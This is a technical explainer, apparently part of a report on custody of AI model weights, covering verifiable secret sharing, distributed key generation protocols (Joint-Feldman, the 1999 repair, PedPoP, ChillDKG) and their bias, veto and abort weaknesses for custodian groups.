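Protocols that have to finish add two rounds of messages. In the first, every member whose check failed broadcasts a complaint. In the second, the dealer broadcasts the share of each member who complained, and everyone applies Feldman's check to it. If the dealer publishes 10 for member 3, all five can see that 2¹⁰ = 12, and member 3 adopts 10 as its share. If the dealer repeats the 9 or stays silent, the members disqualify the dealer. They all reach the same verdict because they saw the same messages.

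False complaints give an adversary no new information about an honest dealer's key. The dealer answers a complaint by publishing the complaining member's share, but only corrupted members complain about an honest dealer, and the adversary already has their shares. If at most k − 1 members are corrupted, k or more complaints prove that the dealer cheated. The members should then disqualify the dealer without waiting for its answers, which would make a full quorum of shares public.

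Published shares can still weaken the key later. Suppose members 4 and 5 complain falsely, and the dealer publishes their shares, whose values are 5 and 4. Member 1 can now combine these with its own share and compute the key alone. Anyone who later steals a single unpublished share can do the same. A group that expects to keep a key for years would do better to discard it after any complaint, replace whoever is at fault and run the procedure again. This restores the full quorum, but it also lets any member stop a run by complaining.

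In *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, Pedersen (1992) has the sender sign each share, so that a member who receives a false one can publish it with the signature. Everyone can then see who sent it, and no true share becomes public. Signing does not help a member who receives nothing, because they have no signed message to show.

Komlo and colleagues warn that complaint and voting rounds are hard to implement correctly. These rounds also depend on how many members are honest. According to *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority*, most work on VSS assumes an honest majority mainly because a protocol can then guarantee that a corrupted recipient cannot stop an honest dealer. The paper proves a variant secure for groups in which most members may be corrupted, such as a 6-of-9 group with five corrupted members.

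### Pedersen's second generator

Feldman's first commitment is g^x, which is harmless when x is a private key whose public key is already published. But a dealer may want to share a secret with no public key, such as the master key of a conventional cipher. Publishing g^x would then let a thief test guesses, and anyone who could compute discrete logarithms would learn the secret. Pedersen's scheme avoids both problems by masking each commitment.

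It requires a second generator, h, chosen so that nobody knows which power of g it is. In the toy group, let h be 3. The dealer draws a second random polynomial, say 7 + 4X + X², and commits to the two sets of coefficients in pairs:

- 2⁵ · 3⁷ = 18
- 2³ · 3⁴ = 4
- 2² · 3¹ = 12

Member 3 receives the value of each polynomial at 3, which is 10 for the first and 6 for the second. It checks that 2¹⁰ · 3⁶ equals 18 · 4³ · 12⁹ modulo 23, and both sides come to 8. If the dealer had sent 9 and 6, the left side would have been 4.

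The second polynomial hides the first. The commitment 18 equals both 2⁵ · 3⁷ and 2⁰ · 3⁹, and each of the eleven possible secrets has exactly one mask that produces 18. Even an attacker with unlimited computing power therefore learns nothing about the secret from the commitments. Such an attacker also learns nothing about it from any k − 1 shares.

In return, members receive shares twice as long as the secret, and the guarantee that the shares fit together now depends on discrete logarithms being hard to compute. In a group as small as the toy one, the dealer can look up that 3 = 2⁸ and send member 3 the pair 9 and 2 instead of 10 and 6. The false pair passes because 2⁹ · 3² is also 8. Pedersen's proof shows that a dealer who can cheat must also be able to solve the logarithm, because two different pairs that both pass reveal the exponent, here (10 − 9)/(2 − 6) = 8 modulo 11.

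This protection fails if the dealer chooses h. Pedersen proposes that a trusted centre choose it, or that the participants choose it by a joint coin toss. Designers can also derive h by hashing a published phrase to a group element, so that nobody knows its exponent.

Pedersen showed that a scheme in which only the dealer sends messages cannot guarantee both secrecy and consistent shares against unlimited computing power. Suppose even a dealer with unlimited computing power could not make a member accept a share inconsistent with the others. Then k − 1 members with the same power could try every possible share for one more member until one passed the check. That share would be consistent with their own, so together the k shares would give them the secret.

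The two schemes also differ in how long the discrete logarithm has to remain hard. With Feldman's commitments, it must stay hard for as long as the secret matters. With Pedersen's, it must stay hard only until the dealer sends the last share, because the dealer can cheat only by finding the exponent of h before then, and a quantum computer built ten years later would be too late to help. This does not make the wrapping key any safer, because the dealer publishes the corresponding public key, g^x, and an attacker can try to recover x from that instead.

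Pedersen's commitments also do not show that the shares belong to the published public key, whereas Feldman's do because his first commitment is that key. A dealer who uses Pedersen's scheme, or who shares a key whose public half is not of the form g^x, must also prove the link or let the members run the test signatures described earlier. Masking is more useful when many dealers contribute to one key and each must commit to its contribution before seeing the others'.

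### Checks that outsiders can make

Feldman's and Pedersen's schemes let each member check only their own share, whereas publicly verifiable secret sharing lets anyone check every share. The dealer encrypts each share under the recipient's public key and publishes the results, with a proof that each one contains the share the commitments require. The proof does not reveal the share, so an auditor or a foreign government can verify the whole distribution without holding any secret, even before the members have decrypted their shares. Publishing the encrypted shares also avoids disputes over private delivery. Komlo and colleagues decided against this method because it complicates the protocol. It also leaves an encrypted copy of every share in public, so anyone who later steals the decryption keys of k members, or breaks the encryption, can reconstruct the key. For a long-lived wrapping key,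 custodians may prefer to show the encrypted shares only to named auditors.

### A machine as the dealer

VSS makes the shares consistent, but a dealer can pass all these checks and still know the key or have chosen it non-randomly. In the toy example, the commitments are 9, 8 and 4 whether the dealer has forgotten the key, 5, or written it down, and whether it chose 5 at random or picked it from a list.

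One response is to make the dealer a machine. A hardware security module draws the key, computes the shares, encrypts each one for its recipient and wipes its memory. No person ever sees the key, which is a real improvement on a security officer with a laptop. But Connolly and colleagues' conditions still apply, and the members now have to trust more people than the one they removed:

- the designers of the random-number generator
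- the programmers of the firmware, and anyone who can approve an update to it
- the staff who configure the module, since one that can back up its keys can back up this one
- everyone who handled the device between the factory and the ceremony.

Laboratory tests help catch honest mistakes. They offer less protection against a dishonest manufacturer, because the laboratory tests a different unit from the one the members use. Such a manufacturer could also learn the keys without the module transmitting anything, if the firmware computed each key from the device's serial number and a secret kept at the factory. The keys would pass any statistical test for randomness, but the manufacturer could recompute them.

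Members can guard against a predictable key by contributing randomness. The module first publishes a commitment to its own random number. Each member then publishes a commitment to their own number and enters that number into the module, which adds all the numbers, including its own, to make the private key. The public key must equal the product of all the commitments, so the members can check that the module used every contribution. A manufacturer who can predict the module's number still cannot predict the key if at least one member's number was random and stayed secret. However, the module still computes the whole private key, so this method does not stop it from keeping a copy.

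For that, the members depend on evidence that the module erased the key:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A signed statement by the operator | Somebody is answerable for the erasure | Whether the erasure took place |
| A report signed by the module | The module ran known firmware and executed its erase command | Flaws in the firmware, and the honesty of the manufacturer who certified the module's signing key |
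| Witnesses at the ceremony | The operators followed the script | What happened inside the module |
| Physical destruction of the module | This device can no longer release the key | Copies made earlier, and keys that the manufacturer can recompute |

This evidence concerns one device, but the members need to know that no copy of the secret exists anywhere. Inspecting the module cannot establish that, because copying a number leaves the original unchanged. Custodians can only limit the ways a copy could get out. They can buy a module from ordinary stock at short notice, so that a saboteur has little time to tamper with it. They can choose one with no radio or backup function, and let it output only the public values and the encrypted shares. Witnesses can watch throughout, as they do at the ceremonies for the DNSSEC root key, which anchors the signatures on internet domain names. The members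 can then have the module destroyed.

Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends partly on the key. A developer can limit the damage from a secret copy of the signing key by replacing that key every year, but replacing the wrapping key does not protect encrypted files that have already been stolen.

It also depends on whom the split is meant to restrain. A developer that mainly fears outside thieves can reasonably let its own security staff run the module, since it already trusts them with much else. The arrangement makes little sense for stopping the developer or its government from acting alone. In Forethought's nine-state project, one state would have to supply or operate the module, and the other eight could not confirm that it had not kept the key.

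## Generating the key jointly when some members cheat

A group doesn't need a dealer if every member deals part of the key. Each member draws a random number and shares it among the whole group by VSS. The private key is the sum of these numbers, but nobody adds them up. Each member adds the shares it has received, and the total is its share of the key. This works because polynomials add point by point. If two members use the polynomials f₁ and f₂, then f₁(3) + f₂(3) is member 3's point on the polynomial f₁ + f₂, whose constant term is the sum of the two secrets.

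Cryptographers call such a procedure distributed key generation (DKG). One honest member is enough to make the key unpredictable if the others choose their numbers without knowing anything about the honest member's number. The main difficulty is enforcing this condition when members may lie, speak last or drop out.

### Joint-Feldman, step by step

Torben Pedersen proposed the best-known DKG protocol in 1991. Some authors call it Pedersen's DKG and others Joint-Feldman, because every member acts as a dealer in Feldman's scheme. In a k-of-n group it runs as follows:

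1. Member i draws a random polynomial fᵢ(X) = zᵢ + aᵢ₁X + aᵢ₂X² + …, of degree at most k − 1. The constant term, zᵢ, is that member's contribution to the key.
2. Member i broadcasts a commitment to each coefficient (g^zᵢ, g^aᵢ₁ and so on) and privately sends the value fᵢ(j) to each member j.
3. Member j applies Feldman's check to every value and broadcasts a complaint against any dealer whose value fails or does not arrive.
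4. Each accused dealer broadcasts the disputed values. The group disqualifies a dealer who receives k or more complaints, leaves one unanswered, or answers with a value that fails the check.
5. The remaining dealers form the qualified set, Q. The public key y is the product of g^zᵢ over all i in Q, and member j's share xⱼ is the sum of fᵢ(j) over the same set. The private key x is the sum of the contributions zᵢ, which nobody computes.

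The table shows a run with five members and a quorum of three in the toy group, where g = 2. Each dealer also keeps one value for itself.

| Dealer | Polynomial (modulo 11) | 2^zᵢ (modulo 23) | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 | To 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 + 7X + X² | 16 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 + 2X + 6X² | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 + 10X + 3X² | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 + 5X + 8X² | 18 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
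| 5 | 7 + X + 6X² | 13 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Combined | 5 + 3X + 2X² | 9 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 4 |

The bottom row holds the same public key and shares as the earlier examples with a dealer, but here nobody has ever written down the private key, 5. Each member knows only its own row and the column of values it received.

Joint-Feldman meets three of the custodians' four goals if at most k − 1 members are corrupted and at least k are honest. No coalition smaller than the quorum can compute the key. The shares are consistent with one another because every dealing that survives the complaints is consistent. Nobody can block the run, because an honest dealer always survives the complaints and a dishonest one can at most get its own contribution thrown out.

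The remaining goal is that nobody steers the key, and here the protocol fails.

### Choosing the last bit of the key

Rosario Gennaro, Stanisław Jarecki, Hugo Krawczyk and Tal Rabin discovered the problem in 1999. Pedersen's protocol was in wide use by the time their journal article, *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems*, appeared in 2007. Their attack works because the members publish their values g^zᵢ in step 2 but do not settle the qualified set until step 4, so attackers can compute the possible public keys before choosing which one the group will get.

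Suppose that members 4 and 5 are corrupted and want a public key whose last bit is 0. In step 2, member 5 sends false values to members 1 and 2. Both will complain, but it takes three complaints to disqualify a dealer. Member 5 can therefore stay in by answering the two complaints truthfully, or get disqualified by having member 4 add a third.

By now all five public values are known. The attackers multiply them and get 9 with member 5's value and 6 without it. They prefer the even number, so member 4 complains. The group disqualifies member 5 and adopts 6 as its public key. If the first product had been even, member 4 would not have complained.

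In a group of realistic size, about half of all public keys are even. The attackers get an even key on the first attempt half the time. Otherwise, they can drop member 5 to get a second candidate, which is even half the time. Their chance of success is 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 3/4, compared with 1/2 under a fair procedure.

The same trick works for any property of the public key that the attackers can test. It can also work with one corrupted member, who sends a false value to one honest member and then decides whether to answer the complaint. More attackers can choose from more keys. In a group of nine, four attackers can each stay in or drop out, which gives them 16 candidate keys. They fail only if all 16 end in the wrong bit, which happens about once in 65,000 runs. To the honest members, each departure looks like a faulty device.

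A member who speaks last can do more damage, without anyone dropping out. Katz describes a corrupted member who waits for everyone else's broadcasts, computes its own messages many times with fresh random numbers, and sends the version that produces the public key it likes best. With about a million tries, it can choose the last twenty bits of the key. Its messages pass every check, so the other members have no grounds for a complaint.

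Making everyone publish a sealed commitment to g^zᵢ before anyone reveals a value stops a member who speaks late from choosing its number to suit the others'. But as Katz points out, a corrupted member can still wait until the others have opened their commitments and then refuse to open its own. If the group goes on without that member, the attacker again has two keys to choose from. A complete fix must also stop members from withdrawing their contributions once they can see the result.

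### Fixing the contributions before anyone sees them

The 1999 repair has two stages of three rounds each. In the first stage, the members settle who contributes while Pedersen's commitments, which use the second generator h, keep all contributions hidden. The members compute the public key only in the second stage.

1. Member i draws its polynomial fᵢ and a second, masking polynomial fᵢ′. It broadcasts a Pedersen commitment to each pair of coefficients, g^a · h^b, and privately sends fᵢ(j) and fᵢ′(j) to each member j.
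2. Members check their pairs against the commitments and broadcast complaints.
3. Accused dealers broadcast the disputed pairs. The group disqualifies dealers by the same rules as before, which settles Q. Each member adds up the values it received from dealers in Q to get its share. The private key now has a definite value, but nobody can yet compute even the public key.
4. Each member of Q broadcasts Feldman's commitments to the same polynomial, g^zᵢ, g^aᵢ₁ and so on.
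5. Member j checks these against the value fᵢ(j) that it has held since round 1. If they disagree, it broadcasts its pair from that round. Everyone can see that the pair fits dealer i's first set of commitments but not the second, so dealer i has cheated.
6. The members pool their values of fᵢ for every dealer who cheated or stayed silent in round 4. They recover the polynomial and compute g^zᵢ themselves. The public key is the product over everyone in Q, including the cheats.

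In the toy example, suppose that member 5 waits in round 4 until the others have published 16, 6, 2 and 18. Their product is 6, which member 5 prefers to 9, so it stays silent. This time, members 1, 2 and 3 pool the values 3, 0 and 9 that member 5 sent them in round 1. With the usual weights they compute 3·3 − 3·0 + 9 = 18, or 7 modulo 11. They then multiply 6 by 2⁷ = 13 and get the public key 9, the same key as if member 5 had cooperated.

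Attackers cannot steer the key because they must make all their choices without knowing the honest members' contributions. Until the end of round 3, they see only masked commitments and at most k − 1 points on each honest member's polynomial. These are compatible with every possible contribution, so computing power does not help them decide what to contribute or whom to get disqualified. After round 3 they know more but can no longer change the sum. A member also cannot veto the key by refusing to continue, because the others can finish its part.

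Recovering member 5's polynomial makes its contribution public, but the key stays secret because it also includes the honest members' contributions. An attacker might try to expose those too by falsely accusing honest dealers in round 5. This requires a false pair that still fits the dealer's masked commitments, and finding one is as hard as computing which power of g equals h. Anyone who knew that exponent could falsely accuse every honest member, and the group would then recover their polynomials and expose the whole private key. Officials who run this protocol therefore need to know where h came from.

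The protocol needs an honest majority for two reasons. No more than k − 1 members may be corrupted, because k of them could reconstruct the honest contributions during the first stage and choose their own based on them. At least k members must be honest, so that they can recover a missing polynomial by themselves. Together these conditions give the earlier limit, n ≥ 2k − 1, which a 5-of-9 group meets.

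In a 6-of-9 group with four corrupted members, the five honest members cannot recover a dealer's degree-five polynomial, because that takes six points. An attacker can therefore stop the run by sending nothing in round 4. Five points also do not determine the constant term, so a corrupted dealer can publish a false g^zᵢ in round 4, adjust the other commitments to match, and pass all five honest members' checks. If it publishes last, it can choose the false value to cancel everyone else's and produce a public key whose private key it knows. The two-stage repair does not prevent this attack on high quorums, which Benaloh and colleagues described, so a 6-of-9 group still needs each dealer to prove that it knows the exponent behind its published value.

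### What full security guarantees

Gennaro and his co-authors proved that their protocol produces uniformly random keys. Katz states more compactly everything that such a protocol should guarantee. He describes an ideal functionality, an imaginary helper that nobody can bribe, hack or switch off. A real protocol is fully secure if attackers can achieve no more against it than they could against the helper. More exactly, for every efficient attack on the protocol, there must be an attack on the helper that looks the same to any efficient observer who sees the honest members' outputs and the attackers' records.

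For a k-of-n key with at most k − 1 corrupted members, the helper does the following:

1. It asks each corrupted member which share that member would like, and writes down 0 for anyone who does not reply.
2. It draws the private key x at random from all possible values and computes y = g^x.
3. It picks a polynomial of degree at most k − 1 that equals x at position 0 and gives the corrupted members the shares they asked for. If that leaves any freedom, it chooses at random. The polynomial determines the honest members' shares.
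4. It computes a commitment to each share, g raised to the power of that share.
5. It gives every member the public key, the member's own share and all the commitments. The attackers also get the public key and the commitments, even if they have corrupted nobody.

All four of the custodians' goals follow from these lines. The helper never hands out x, and it takes all the shares from one polynomial. It draws x after the attackers have made their only choice, so they cannot influence its value. No one can stop the helper, so every honest member receives a usable share.

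The first line lets the attackers choose their own shares, but their choice tells them nothing about the key and has no effect on it. Suppose members 4 and 5 ask for the shares 5 and 4, and the helper then draws the key x = 5. The only polynomial that fits is 5 + 3X + 2X², so the honest members receive 10, 8 and 10. If the helper had drawn any other key, a different polynomial would have fitted the same two requests.

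Katz allows a cheating member to choose its own share because many efficient protocols cannot prevent it. In the Joint-Feldman table, members 1 to 4 sent member 5 the values 9, 4, 5 and 0, which add up to 7 modulo 11. If member 5 waits for these values before choosing its own polynomial, it can give itself any share it likes. For example, a polynomial with f₅(5) = 8 makes its share 7 + 8 = 4 modulo 11. Katz knows of no natural use of a key in which this matters.

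Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues (2026), in *Chainlink DKG*, disagree. Their protocol is for Chainlink, whose networks of computers supply data to blockchains. They argue that nobody can foresee every use of a key. For example, a lottery won by the holder of the smallest share would be fair if the helper drew all the shares itself, but not if corrupted members could pick theirs. They therefore adopt the stricter definition, which Katz also describes. The looser definition serves custodians of a signing or wrapping key equally well, provided that they never use the shares for another purpose, such as a lottery.

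Katz's definition also assumes that members have private, authenticated connections to one another and a broadcast channel, and that messages arrive within their round. If messages could arrive late, a slow connection could make an honest member look silent. It further assumes that the attackers choose whom to corrupt before the run begins. This is reasonable for a meeting that lasts an afternoon, but less so for a run that takes several weeks while officials in different countries find time for each round.

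### One round is not enough

Busy officials would prefer a protocol in which each member sends messages only once. Katz proved that no such protocol can be unbiased, even if eight of nine members are honest, and regardless of any preparations they have made. Cleve's theorem does not cover this case, because most of the members are honest.

The proof again treats the public key as a coin toss. The corrupted member waits for the other eight messages and works out whether its own honest message would produce heads or tails. If the result would be tails and it wants heads, it draws new random numbers once and sends the resulting message. The remaining step is to show that, for at least one member, the second draw changes the result often enough to matter.

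Two complete honest runs with unrelated random numbers produce different coins half the time. Replacing one member's random numbers at a time turns the first run into the second in nine steps. Whenever the two coins differ, at least one of these steps must have flipped the coin. The chances of a flip at each step therefore add up to at least 1/2, so at least one step has a chance of 1/18 or more. The member whose numbers change at that step can flip the coin this often by drawing new numbers.

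By symmetry, half of these flips go from tails to heads, so that member can get heads with a probability of at least 1/2 + 1/36, or about 53%. This is only the minimum that holds for every one-round protocol. If a protocol just adds the contributions, each new draw has an even chance of giving heads. A single redraw then raises the probability to 75%, and a member who can draw twenty times fails only about once in a million runs. The member never has to abort the run, so the result applies even to protocols that are not guaranteed to finish.

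One way around the proof is a protocol by Katz in which overlapping groups of members agree on secret seeds during two preparatory rounds. The members can then create as many keys as they like in one round each. Every key follows from the seeds by a fixed calculation, so a corrupted member has no random values left to redraw. These keys are not random in the strict sense that the proof uses, but no efficient observer can tell them from random ones. Custodians who create one key and keep it for years still need three rounds in total.

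### Whether a biased key does any harm

Removing the bias takes extra rounds, so some cryptographers have asked whether it is worth removing. The four who found the attack were among the first to ask, and they showed in a 2003 paper and again in the 2007 article that Pedersen's DKG is good enough for threshold Schnorr signatures, the kind that RFC 9591 specifies.

The core of the argument is that attackers can shift the key but must know by how much. In the toy example, honest members 1, 2 and 3 contribute 4 + 9 + 1 = 14, which is 3 modulo 11. Attackers 4 and 5 contribute 6 + 7 = 13, which is 2 modulo 11. They can choose their total of 2 after seeing the honest members' public part, 2³ = 8. But they cannot choose a contribution whose exponent they do not know, because they must send consistent shares of that exponent to at least k honest members, and those shares determine it.

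Suppose that steering made it easy to find the private key. An attacker who found the key, 5, could subtract its own contribution, 2, and get 3, the discrete logarithm of 8. But 8 came from the honest members and could have been any random group element. The attacker would therefore have a general method for computing discrete logarithms, which nobody is known to have. The full proof uses a similar argument for attackers who forge a signature without finding the key.

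This also limits what a member gains by choosing twenty bits of the public key. The member has narrowed down the public keys the group might end up with, but does not know the private key for any of them. A trusted dealer who picks the private key from a list is far more dangerous.

*Aggregatable Distributed Key Generation* (Gurkan, Jovanovic and colleagues, 2021) turns this reasoning into a general goal. Gurkan and colleagues argue that requiring keys to be indistinguishable from random ones is convenient, because such a DKG can replace a dealer anywhere, but that it makes protocols slower and harder to build. They instead require the protocol to be robust and "security-preserving", meaning that anyone who can break the threshold version of a scheme could also break the original. Katz describes a helper that matches this goal, which shows the attackers a random public key and lets them add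 a number of their choice to the corresponding private key.

For the wrapping key, the argument has to cover encryption. In textbook ElGamal encryption, the ciphertext of a message m under the public key y is g^r and m · y^r, where r is a fresh random number. If the attackers have shifted the private key by an amount d, anyone who knows d can convert a ciphertext for the unshifted key into one for the shifted key by multiplying its second half by (g^r)^d. Reading messages under the shifted key is therefore no easier than reading them under a random one. But this conversion depends on the algebra of textbook ElGamal. Practical systems usually hash y^r to make a key for a conventional cipher, and nobody can convert a hash this way, so those systems need a different proof.

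For Schnorr signatures, the proof with Pedersen's DKG gives a weaker bound on a forger's chances. Getting the same proven strength requires a larger cryptographic group, so the fewer rounds during setup come with more computation for every signature. *FROST* (2020), the IETF's early draft of RFC 9591, adds that the faster signing methods from the 2003 work must limit how many signatures the signers produce at the same time. That could inconvenience custodians who have to sign many files in one session.

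Newer proofs have narrowed these gaps for particular protocols. *From TS-SUF-2 to TS-SUF-4* (2026) strengthens FROST2, a variant of the signing protocol in the draft, and proves that it stays secure when the members create their key with PedPoP. In PedPoP, the members run Pedersen's DKG, and each also proves that it knows its own contribution. The security proof treats the hash function as ideal and relies on a stronger assumption than the difficulty of computing a single discrete logarithm.

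The bias is a security problem for ECDSA, a signature standard that many software-signing tools use. Breidenbach and colleagues, citing work by Jens Groth and Victor Shoup, warn that Pedersen's DKG makes threshold ECDSA insecure. Schemes in this family need a fresh secret number for every signature as well as a long-term key, and threshold versions often create both with the same DKG. A developer who replaced Schnorr signatures with ECDSA for compatibility could therefore make a tolerable bias exploitable for forging releases, without changing the key-generation software.

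How much harm bias does depends on the scheme that uses the key, but a veto or a lost key does harm under any scheme. A group that cannot finish key generation has no key to encrypt its weights with, and one with inconsistent shares may be unable to decrypt them. For a Schnorr signing key, Joint-Feldman with an honest majority is a better choice than an unbiased protocol that any single member can stop, because the group still gets its key and the attackers can only influence a few bits of the public key, which is of no use to them.

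Custodians rarely have to make that choice, because protocols with neither defect are fast enough for them. The Chainlink protocol, which Breidenbach and colleagues base on a textbook design by Dan Boneh and Shoup, also fixes the contributions before anyone can see them. Each dealer encrypts its dealing and shares the decryption key among the other dealers by VSS. Once the group has agreed on a list of dealings, it opens them all, including those from dealers who have since stopped responding. In tests across eight data centres, a run took less than three seconds with seven members and about six with sixteen. These tests used a broadcast service that tolerates corruption of fewer than a third of the members, or at most two in a group of nine. Even if a version that tolerated four took a hundred times as long, it would add only minutes to an in-person ceremony.

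The stronger objection to unbiased protocols is their complexity. The 1999 repair doubles the number of rounds and adds to the complaint handling, which is the easiest part to get wrong. A programming error in round 6 could do more harm than the bias that round is meant to prevent. For a signing key, officials could reasonably prefer a well-reviewed version of Joint-Feldman, as long as a published proof covers its use with their exact signature scheme.

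The wrapping key needs a stricter standard because the developer may well change the encryption software around it during its long use. If the key is uniformly random, nobody has to check after each change whether a bias from key generation has become dangerous.

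## When one participant can stop the run

Joint-Feldman and its 1999 repair finish despite cheating members because the group settles every complaint during the run. Many newer protocols do not settle complaints, so the run stops if a check fails or a message does not arrive, and people look for the cause afterwards. The 1999 repair and the textbook design by Boneh and Shoup were the only explicit protocols Katz knew of that both prevent bias and always finish. Custodians who choose from the rest of the literature may well choose a protocol that a single member can stop.

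### Four grades of guarantee

Cryptographers call such a stop an abort. Cohen, Garay and Zikas distinguish three kinds in *Broadcast-Optimal 2-Round MPC*, based on what the honest members have at the end. Robustness, also known as guaranteed output delivery, is stronger than all three. The table runs from weakest to strongest and assumes that member 9 of a nine-member group is cheating.

| Guarantee | What the eight honest members may see | What they know afterwards |
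|---|---|---|
| Selective abort | Some see a finished key, others an error | Only their own result |
| Unanimous abort | All see a finished key, or all see an error | Whether the run failed, but not who caused it |
| Identifiable abort | All see a finished key, or all see an error and the same culprit's name | Whom to remove before trying again |
| Robustness | All see a finished key | That the key is ready to use |

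In a selective abort, the attacker chooses which members get an error, so no member can tell from their own screen whether the others succeeded.

If the protocol identifies a culprit each time a run fails and the group removes that member, three corrupted members can cause at most three failures. Unanimous abort doesn't identify a culprit, so the same member can stop every run.

None of the three kinds of abort guarantees fairness, the property that either everyone learns the result or nobody does. A cheating participant may see the new public key first and then decide whether the others get it.

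### How PedPoP works

Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg designed PedPoP to create keys for FROST, the signing protocol that they introduced in 2020 and that RFC 9591 now describes. The name stands for Pedersen's DKG with proofs of possession. In a k-of-n group it has five steps:

1. As in Joint-Feldman, member i draws a random polynomial fᵢ and broadcasts commitments to its coefficients. It adds a proof that it knows its contribution, zᵢ.
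2. Every member checks all the proofs and aborts if one fails.
3. Member i privately sends the value fᵢ(j) to each member j, then deletes everything except its own value, fᵢ(i).
4. Member j applies Feldman's check to each value it received and aborts if one fails.
5. Member j computes its share and the public key as in Joint-Feldman, but always with every member's contribution included.

Members send messages in only two rounds, and k can be anything up to n. There are no complaints and no disqualifications.

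The proofs in step 1 prevent the attack on high quorums in which a member cancels out everyone else's contribution. For example, two members in the toy group want a 2-of-2 key, and member 1 contributes 4 by publishing 2⁴ = 16. Member 2 waits for this and then picks the joint private key itself, say 1, whose public key is 2. It publishes 2/16 = 3 modulo 23 as its own contribution, so the product of the two published values is 16 · 3 = 2.

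Member 2 still has to send member 1 a value that passes Feldman's check. It picks 5 and publishes 2⁵/3 = 3 as its other commitment. Member 1 computes 2⁵ and 3 · 3, gets 9 for both, and accepts. Member 2 now knows the entire private key, although the rules require both members to use the key.

In a group of realistic size, member 2 would not know which power of g it had published, and the proof exposes this. To prove that it knows the exponent of 16, an honest member 1 draws a random number, say 3, and publishes 2³ = 8. It then hashes its member number, a label for the run and the two published values to get a challenge, say 5. Member 1 answers 3 + 4·5 = 23, or 1 modulo 11, and anyone can check that 2¹ equals 8 · 16⁵ modulo 23. Someone who did not know the 4 could not compute the answer. Because the hash covers the member number and the label, nobody can copy another member's proof or reuse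 one from an earlier run.

A member can make PedPoP fail in several ways, which differ in who notices:

- It can send nothing in step 1, or an invalid proof. Everyone notices.
- It can send different commitments to different members. They notice only if they compare what they received. Komlo and Goldberg assume that members broadcast honestly, and suggest a trusted server or an extra round of comparison to make sure.
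- It can send a false private value in step 3, or none. Only the recipient notices.
- It can claim to have received a false value when the value was correct. Only the accused sender knows that the claim is false.

### One official's veto

In a 6-of-9 group, four members must refuse to make an existing key unusable, but one refusal is enough to stop the group from creating a key with PedPoP.

A participant may have a reason to refuse to take part. Suppose a developer holds the only key to its weights and has promised to hand control to nine officials, one of whom is its own employee. The developer keeps sole control until the nine have a key, so it gains from every failed run.

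The employee may face no consequences for making a run fail. Suppose the employee is member 9 and sends member 3 a false value. Member 3 aborts and accuses member 9, who replies that the value was correct and member 3 is lying. Unless members sign their private messages, the other seven cannot tell who is right. Even with signatures, member 9 can send nothing and blame the network. An official who openly refuses to unlock a model has to defend that choice, but repeated setup failures look like technical faults.

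### Steering the key by restarting

After step 1 of PedPoP, anyone can compute the public key by multiplying the published contributions. Members don't send their private values until step 3, so a member who dislikes the key can withhold theirs and hope that the group starts again with fresh random numbers.

Suppose the member wants the last bit of the public key to be 0 and the group allows r restarts. The member sees up to r + 1 keys and fails only if all of them end in 1, so its chance of success is 1 − 2^−(r+1). With no restarts this is 50%, the same as for an unbiased key. One restart raises it to 75%, three to about 94% and nine to 99.9%. Longer patterns are much harder to fix. With nine restarts, the chance of fixing twenty bits is only about one in 100,000.

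In PedPoP, the last member to speak can bias the key without a restart by redrawing its contribution, as in Joint-Feldman. Restarts matter more in protocols with sealed contributions, where the last member to open can only refuse to open and wait for the next run.

Komlo and Goldberg acknowledge the problem but expect any sensible group to investigate a failure before trying again, which keeps r small. They add that a party to TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, can also skew a session key by reconnecting. That comparison is weak for custody because no custodian is meant to know the group's key, while both ends of a TLS connection are meant to know the session key.

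A group can also record the public key of every aborted run. Ten aborted keys ending in 1, followed by an accepted key ending in 0, would occur by chance about once in 2,000 times. But the record only helps against patterns that somebody checks for, and an attacker can choose one that nobody else would check.

### A key that only some members hold

A failed run wastes time, but if it fails for only some members, the group can lose the model. Ruffing and Nick's *ChillDKG* describes the danger with a 2-of-3 Bitcoin wallet. A dishonest member sends a valid value to one honest member and an invalid value to the other. The second sees an error, while the first sees a finished key and pays money into the wallet. Only one honest member has a usable share, so nobody can spend the money without the dishonest member's help.

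The same thing can happen to model weights. In a 6-of-9 group, member 9 sends true values to members 1 to 4 and false ones to members 5 to 8. Members 5 to 8 see errors and discard what they have received. Members 1 to 4 see a finished key, and one of them passes the public key to the developer. The developer's staff encrypt the weights with a file key, encrypt the file key with the public key, and delete the unencrypted weights. Only members 1 to 4 and member 9 hold shares, so even if member 9 cooperates, the group has just five of the six shares needed to decrypt the weights.

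If member 9 sends true values to five members instead of four, the others cannot form a quorum without it. Member 9 then has a permanent veto over the model and can demand something in return for lifting it.

The honest members cannot repair the damage themselves. Members 5 to 8 need their values of member 9's polynomial, but determining that polynomial takes six points, and the honest members hold only four or five true ones. Joint-Feldman avoids this because an accused dealer must either publish the disputed values or drop out of the sum.

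Comparing broadcasts does not prevent the split, because the false values are sent privately and every member may hold the same commitments. Nick and Ruffing point out in *No More Guesswork* that a programmer can study the FROST papers, implement broadcast and encryption correctly, and still build a broken system. Members need to agree on whether the run succeeded as well as on what they received. They also found in 2025 that ChatGPT models treated "reliable" broadcast as meaning only that messages arrive, without accounting for dishonest senders.

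Software libraries have often left the problem to their users. In *The Key to FROST*, Nick, Bickers and Ruffing found that three FROST implementations did not include a secure way for members to agree on the outcome. Officials who buy a custody system built on such a library need to ask who wrote the code for that step.

### ChillDKG's success certificate

Ruffing and Nick designed ChillDKG, a draft specification for Bitcoin software, to fill this gap. It adds encryption and agreement to a simplified version of PedPoP. Each member has a long-term key pair and needs authentic copies of the others' public keys. A coordinator relays all the messages, and the key stays secret even if the coordinator is dishonest. The run has four steps:

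1. Each member sends the coordinator its commitments, its proof, and a separately encrypted value for every member.
2. The coordinator combines these messages and sends the results to everyone.
3. Each member checks the proofs and its own share. If everything is correct, the member signs the transcript, a record that includes the quorum, the combined commitments, the members' public keys and the encrypted shares.
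4. The coordinator collects the signatures and sends everyone the full list. A member accepts the key only after receiving valid signatures on the same transcript from all n members.

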